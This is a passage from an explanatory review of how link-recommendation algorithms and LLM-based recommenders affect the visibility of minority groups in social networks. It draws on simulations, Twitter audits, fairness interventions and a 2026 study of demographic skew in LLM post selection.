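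| ρ_m | ρ_M | Minority's share of existing links | Its share of two-link suggestions | Minority's visibility after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 83% | 62% | falls |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | nearly all | nearly all | little change |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | almost none | almost none | little change |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 17% | 11% | falls |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 44% | 52% | rises |

In the first row, both groups prefer to link to the other. The minority starts with a huge advantage because the majority, with 70% of the members, mostly follows it. But a friend of a friend is often back in the user's own group, so friend-of-friend suggestions send many majority users to other majority members. The minority loses part of its advantage, though by this calculation its share of suggestions still far exceeds its share of the population. This return to the user's own group also explains why the minority's links became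 more inward-looking while its visibility fell, a result that surprised Ferrara and colleagues.

In the second and third rows, everyone prefers the same group. Nearly all links already point there, and a second step changes nothing.

The last two rows are on either side of a tipping point. The algorithms strengthen the majority when both groups have a preference of 0.8, but they strengthen the minority when its preference is 0.9 and the majority's is 0.7. The tipping point again depends on how $s_m h_m$ compares with $s_M h_M$, which puts G4 on the same side as the last row.

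In these simulations, the effect of a minority's size depended on whether the groups were homophilic. When the majority was heterophilic, smaller minorities generally lost more visibility. When both groups were homophilic, larger minorities lost more under the three similar algorithms, perhaps because a small minority had few places in the top 10% to lose.

### The majority's homophily

Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, help to show which group's behaviour matters more. They applied PageRank and Who-to-follow, without repeated rounds, to synthetic networks of 2,000 people. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to see which settings best predicted the minority's representation in the top ranks. For PageRank, the majority's homophily accounted for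 61% of the predictive importance, the minority's homophily for 31%, and the size of the minority for only 8%.

These percentages depend on the range of settings tested, but the order fits the incoming-link formula, in which the larger group's homophily weighs more.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also switched the mechanisms on and off. With only the rich-get-richer effect, inequality among individuals was moderate and both groups were fairly represented at the top. Under-representation appeared only when homophily was present. This fits the simulations of repeated rounds, in which concentration grew in both groups regardless of which was ahead.

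They suggest that a minority facing a homophilic majority could gain visibility by becoming more homophilic than the majority. This may be poor advice for small groups. Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024) show analytically that when a minority makes up less than 25% of a network, greater homophily among its members can reduce its structural visibility. They call this a homophily trap. The minority in G1 is 10% of the network and gains from its homophily, but this doesn't directly contradict the 2024 result, because G1 has a neutral majority by design and the measure is the number of suggestions.

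### Why the simulations differ

In Fabbri's study, homophilic minorities keep gaining exposure, while in Ferrara's, most algorithms leave an existing advantage unchanged. The results differ partly because the studies use different measures. Exposure counts suggestions in the current round, so it changes as soon as a recommender begins to favour a few accounts. Ferrara's PageRank measure counts how many minority members hold top positions. If a recommender concentrates its suggestions on 500 minority members who are already in the top 10%, the minority's exposure rises, but the number of minority members in the top 10% may not change.

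The starting networks also matter. In G1 the minority begins with 14% of incoming links and has plenty of room to grow. In Ferrara and colleagues' networks with a homophilic minority and a heterophilic majority, the minority already has nearly all the links. A loss for the minority also means different things in the two studies. The heterophilic minority in G3 is below parity, while Ferrara and colleagues' minorities in networks where both groups are heterophilic lose part of a large surplus.

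Removing links at random takes followers from accounts roughly in proportion to how many they have, so on its own it should hardly change how concentrated followers are. But it makes new links a larger share of the total. After 30 rounds, someone who began with 30 links has nearly two thirds of their links from the recommender, compared with about 40% in Fabbri's networks, and an established hub keeps its position only if the algorithm keeps recommending it.

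The choice of algorithm matters most for the concentration of followers. Four of Ferrara's five algorithms increased it, and the fifth, Node2Vec, reduced it. Node2Vec recommends people in similar surroundings, so having many followers brings no automatic advantage. It also changed the minority's visibility less than common-followed, which produced the largest swings in both directions. Common-followed favors people who follow many accounts rather than people with many followers, so it can create a new set of hubs. This may be why its effects were so large.

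Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents Node2Vec as a more robust alternative that can mitigate polarization. The simulations support a weaker claim. When both groups were homophilic, Node2Vec reduced the majority's in-group links but increased the minority's, and in the original paper Ferrara and colleagues describe the result as segregation. They also assumed without testing that all five algorithms gave equally relevant suggestions, and they included no random baseline. Recommending strangers at random would also spread followers out, so lower concentration alone doesn't make Node2Vec a good replacement.

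## Do recommenders amplify inequality? Baselines, platform evidence and remedies

Whether a recommender is found to amplify inequality can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Researchers have used three baselines for a group: its share of the members, its share of existing links, and the share of new links it would have gained without the recommender.

Suppose a minority makes up 30% of a network but has only 20% of the followers. The recommender gives it 25% of the suggestions, and users accept suggestions of both groups equally often. Without the recommender, the minority would have received 27% of new links. (All of these numbers are invented.)

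| Baseline | Minority's figure | Verdict on a 25% share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members | 30% | amplification, because the minority is 5 points short |
| Share of existing links | 20% | reduction, because the minority's share of links will rise |
| Share of new links without the recommender | 27% | amplification, because the minority was catching up faster |

Comparison with population share can reveal a gap but not its cause, since the network may have been unequal already. The link baseline is lenient because any improvement on a bad starting point counts in the algorithm's favour. Only comparison with the network as it would be without a recommender isolates the algorithm's effect, but nobody can observe that network.

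The 2020 study compares a group's visibility with its share of the population, using Δ, and an individual's visibility with their in-degree, using recommendations per follower. These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. If a 30% minority has half of all followers and receives 40% of the suggestions, its Δ is +0.48, but its members get 0.8 times the average number of suggestions per follower, while majority members get 1.2 times the average.

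Ferrara and colleagues use the minority's visibility in the starting network as their baseline. The Columbia theorem behind the Instagram glass ceiling uses growth without a recommender. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the theorem, the minority's share of links settles below its population share without the recommender, and lower still with it. In that model, the recommender amplifies inequality on either baseline.

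The timing of the comparison matters too. In the simulations of *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could distribute followers more evenly at first but much less evenly in the long term. Some of the effect persisted after the simulated platform stopped recommending links, because the added links had changed how the network grew on its own.

### What happened on Twitter

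Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and gave it to all users within about a week. Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained followers roughly 15% faster than before, while accounts with over 100,000 gained them 50% faster.

Su and colleagues found that, in data from October 2015, the most popular accounts received fewer suggestions per follower than others. By the 2020 study's baseline for individuals, the recommender was slightly biased against these accounts, which contradicts the obvious explanation that it suggested them too often.

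Popular accounts' growth rate rose so sharply partly because they had been growing slowly. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If the recommender added 0.05 percentage points to both daily rates, an illustrative figure from Su and colleagues, the large accounts would grow 50% faster than before and the small ones 17% faster, which is close to what happened.

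But whether the rich got richer still depends on the measure. In this example, the large accounts' growth rate was 0.2 percentage points below the small accounts' before the launch, and it still is afterwards. The recommender raises the large accounts' share of *new* followers, yet the ratio of large to small follower counts keeps shrinking at the same pace. On the real Twitter, the share of new follows going to accounts with over 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%. (Users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion of a very popular account, which the example leaves out.)

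Su and colleagues grouped users by follower count and did not study demographics. Their result applies to minorities only indirectly, because a group with few very popular accounts would probably have gained less than a group with many. They also doubt that anyone can define the right counterfactual over the long term. Without the recommender, people might have turned to third-party lists of accounts to follow, which could have favoured celebrities even more.

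Su and colleagues describe an experiment by Daly and others on a smaller network, IBM's internal social network. Daly's team divided users into groups of about 600 and gave each group a different recommender. The friend-of-friend method again favoured people who were already popular.

### Twenty accounts during the 2022 midterms

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" recommender from a user's side in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*. They created 20 automated accounts, four for each of five US Senate races, and each began by following one candidate. Half then followed accounts that the recommender suggested, while the other half followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted. For comparison, the researchers sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates.

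The recommender led its accounts into tightly knit circles, where the people they followed had denser links with one another than in the retweet group, and more of those links were mutual. These circles resembled echo chambers in structure but were more politically mixed. For recommender accounts that began with a Republican, 20% of the people they ended up following leaned right, compared with 79% for the retweet accounts and 43% for the real followers. For accounts that began with a Democrat, the left-leaning shares were 41%, 51% and 47%, respectively.

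How strongly the recommender appears to favour popular accounts also depends on the baseline. The accounts it suggested typically had hundreds of thousands of followers, roughly 8 to 18 times as many as those found through retweets. But they were about as popular as the accounts that the candidates' real followers followed. This second baseline is not free of the recommender's influence, since some of those followers had presumably used "Who to Follow" themselves.

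The audit's main lesson for demographic minorities is that a dense circle of friends of friends can include more than one group. The audit didn't measure how visible women, teenagers or any ethnic group were on Twitter, because Duskin and colleagues recorded only political leaning, and only in the networks of 20 passive accounts, one of which Twitter suspended before the audit ended.

### Has anyone measured the size of the effect?

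In *Effects of social recommendation* (May 2022), Manoel Horta Ribeiro objected that the literature lacked empirical evidence on how large the "algorithmic glass ceiling" is. He suggested that the effect may be hard to separate from the glass ceiling a network develops as it grows, and called for experiments or natural experiments on real platforms.

The closest recent work measures related effects. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same 806 people, collected at the same time in February 2023, which gave them an unusually good baseline. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner. In research on minorities, a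 gap between groups may likewise come from something that merely correlates with membership. However, the study covers political accounts and feeds of posts, not demographic groups and suggestions of whom to follow.

On Bluesky, a rival to Twitter, any user can put together a "starter pack" of accounts for newcomers to follow, much like the hand-made lists that Su and colleagues imagined. *Who Belongs Together?* (Adleyba and Varol, 2026) cites research by Balduf and others which found that packs produced up to 43% of daily follows at their peak, and that inclusion in a pack brought people more followers. In Adleyba and Varol's own sample of 2,718 packs, how closely curators resembled the people they chose varied by demographic attribute and topic. Hand-made lists are therefore not a neutral baseline, though the study doesn't compare them with an algorithm's suggestions.

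Horta Ribeiro's objection thus still seems to hold for demographic minorities, in large part because researchers can seldom get data from platforms. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, note that randomised studies on platforms remain rare for this reason. Outside auditors usually can't see which candidates an algorithm considered and rejected, so they can't tell whether bias comes from the candidate pool or the ranking.

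### Why equal exposure may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to require that each group appear in suggestions in proportion to its size. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated this over 2,500 time steps on a network of 1,000 members, 35% of them in the minority. Connections were mutual, as on LinkedIn, where several of the researchers worked. At the start, the average majority member had 30% more connections than the average minority member.

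With no fairness rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in connections grew from 30% to 60%. An equal-exposure rule reduced the majority's exposure to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the members. Its lead in connections still grew, though more slowly. The average minority member ended up with only about two more connections than without the rule.

This happened partly because people with larger networks used the recommender more often, and most of them were in the majority. Majority members were also more likely to form a connection once a suggestion appeared, since the simulation made the chance of connecting depend on network size, shared contacts and similarity.

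Akpinar and colleagues then tried a stricter rule that equalised the expected number of *connections* each group gained from appearing in suggestions. It worked as intended, and 65.4% of the suggested people who gained a connection belonged to the majority. But each connection is also a gain for the person who was searching, and the rule did not address those gains. When both people in each connection are counted, the majority received 68.7% of the gains, which implies that about 72% of the searchers belonged to the majority.

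The acceptance problem remains even if everyone searches equally often. Akpinar and colleagues proved this in a simpler growth model, in which each newcomer searches once and keeps drawing suggestions until one leads to a connection. If both groups prefer their own members with a strength of 0.8, where 0.5 is neutral, the model's formulas give a 35% minority 32.5% of all link ends without the equal-exposure rule and 33.3% with it. The rule therefore closes about a third of the gap between the minority's share of link ends and its share of the population.

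The simulated network was also one in which the minority would be expected to lose visibility. Its starting probabilities give an *h* of about 0.08 for the minority and 0.11 for the majority. In a network like Pokec, where the minority already receives more than its share of suggestions, strict equal exposure would reduce the minority's visibility. A platform that adopts this rule also adopts population share as its baseline, which may not be the fairest one.

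### The case for cross-group suggestions

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations*, propose changing who sees whom. In their model, people belong to a privileged or an unprivileged group, and everyone wants one opportunity, such as a job or a referral. All opportunities are equally valuable. Some opportunities arrive by luck, more often to privileged people. Anyone who receives more than one passes the extras to randomly chosen contacts, and an extra is wasted if the contact already has one.

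Each contact costs both people a small amount γ, unless the platform recommended the link, in which case it is free. Person *i*'s expected benefit is

$$u_i = 1 - p_{i0}\prod_{j}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_j}{d_j}\right) - \gamma c_i$$

Here $p_{i0}$ is the chance that *i* gets no opportunity by luck, and the product runs over *i*'s contacts. Contact *j* has $d_j$ contacts and passes on $\mu_j$ opportunities on average. $c_i$ is the number of *i*'s contacts that the platform didn't recommend.

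Cross-group links help because a spare opportunity is more likely to reach someone who needs it. Suppose that a privileged person has a 75% chance of receiving two opportunities and otherwise gets none, while an unprivileged person has a 10% chance of the same. Consider a single link between two people with no other contacts, ignoring its cost. If both are privileged, each gains 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, for a total of 0.38. If one is unprivileged, that person gains 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the privileged one gains 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.03, for a total of 0.70. But if a link costs 0.1, the privileged person will refuse it because the cost exceeds their gain. A recommendation that removes the cost makes the link worthwhile for them.

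Dwork and colleagues prove that recommending only cross-group links can raise both the average benefit and the worst-off person's benefit, compared with recommending nothing. The result requires a large population, a large enough difference in privilege, link costs within a certain range, and an unprivileged group no larger than the privileged one. Under similar conditions, cross-group recommendations also reduce inequality below its level without a platform. A platform that recommends nothing can raise inequality above that level, because only privileged people find it worthwhile to form links.

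The weakest assumption is probably that people accept every recommended link. Dwork and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 field experiment by Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill as evidence that people accept connection requests from minority members less often. The model also assumes that nobody prefers their own group, even though acceptance was where the equal-exposure rule had problems. Beyond some number of suggestions, extra links waste opportunities and welfare falls. The proof is a good reason to test cross-group suggestions, but it doesn't predict what would happen on a real platform.

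### Who sees the minority?

The homophilic minorities in the 2020 study gain visibility, but the question of who sees whom applies to them too. Δ counts how often the recommender suggests minority members, but not who receives the suggestions. We can work out half of the answer from the link patterns by following two links at random, as before. The table shows the results for Tuenti-16 and three of the variants that Fabbri and colleagues built from it to simulate repeated rounds.

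| Network | Minority's share of members | Its share of all suggestions | Its share of suggestions to minority users | Its share of suggestions to majority users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuenti-16 | 30% | 34% | 56% | 25% |
| G4 (both groups homophilic) | 30% | 37% | 82% | 18% |
| G1 (majority neutral) | 10% | 16% | 30% | 14% |
| G2 (majority neutral) | 45% | 79% | 93% | 68% |

In Tuenti-16 and G4, minority members make up more than their population share of all suggestions, but less than that share of the suggestions shown to majority users. Their whole surplus comes from suggestions to other minority members. In G1 and G2, where the majority has no preference, the minority gains visibility with both groups. These are estimates for a simple random walk, and ALS or SALSA could give different figures. Still, Δ can be positive whether the majority sees the minority often or the minority is visible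 mostly to its own members.

Whether the second situation is bad depends on what people want from their links. It may suit teenagers looking for other teenagers, but it does not serve a minority that needs jobs or referrals from the majority, at least in Dwork and colleagues' model. With the numbers above, a link between two unprivileged people is worth 0.09 to each, compared with 0.68 for a link to a privileged person. But results on integration differ between models. Dwork and colleagues cite one by Chika Okafor in which completely segregated networks produce equal job outcomes and partly integrated ones produce unequal outcomes. So a platform would need to report suggestions by both sender and receiver group, and know something about what the resulting links are worth.

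### When the recommender reads text

The recommenders discussed so far mostly learn about people from their links. Platforms have begun to add large language models, which can also judge what people write. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 survey respondents whose demographics were known. The experiment ranks posts, not people, so it is only indirect evidence about whom a model would suggest following.

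In each trial, a model chose ten posts from a pool of 100. Pagan and colleagues varied the instructions and the information that came with the text. They used another baseline, the posts that the model saw but did not choose. This comparison isolates the ranking step but does not examine how the pool was formed.

Demographic skew appeared even when the models were given only text. The share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among selected posts than among rejected ones. The share was 2.7 points lower for authors aged 25 to 34, and 1.6 to 2.7 points lower for Black authors, depending on the model. One reason for the age gap is that the models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24.

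Subject matter and style explain only part of the skew. When Pagan and colleagues controlled for the post features they could measure, the demographic associations typically shrank by about a third, and most remained statistically significant. Requests for controversial posts also produced a much larger skew than requests for popular ones.

Adding likes, reposts and follower counts generally widened the gaps, though older authors lost some of their advantage. Even from text alone, the models selected authors who averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they rejected. With engagement data for each post, the average for selected authors rose to about 116,000, similar to the rich-get-richer effect in networks. Also adding the authors' demographics changed little, so withholding them would not have removed the skew.

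A people recommender that used text could make visibility unequal even if the links showed no homophily. This effect could matter most for newcomers, who may have written many posts but have few followers through whom a friend-of-friend algorithm could find them.
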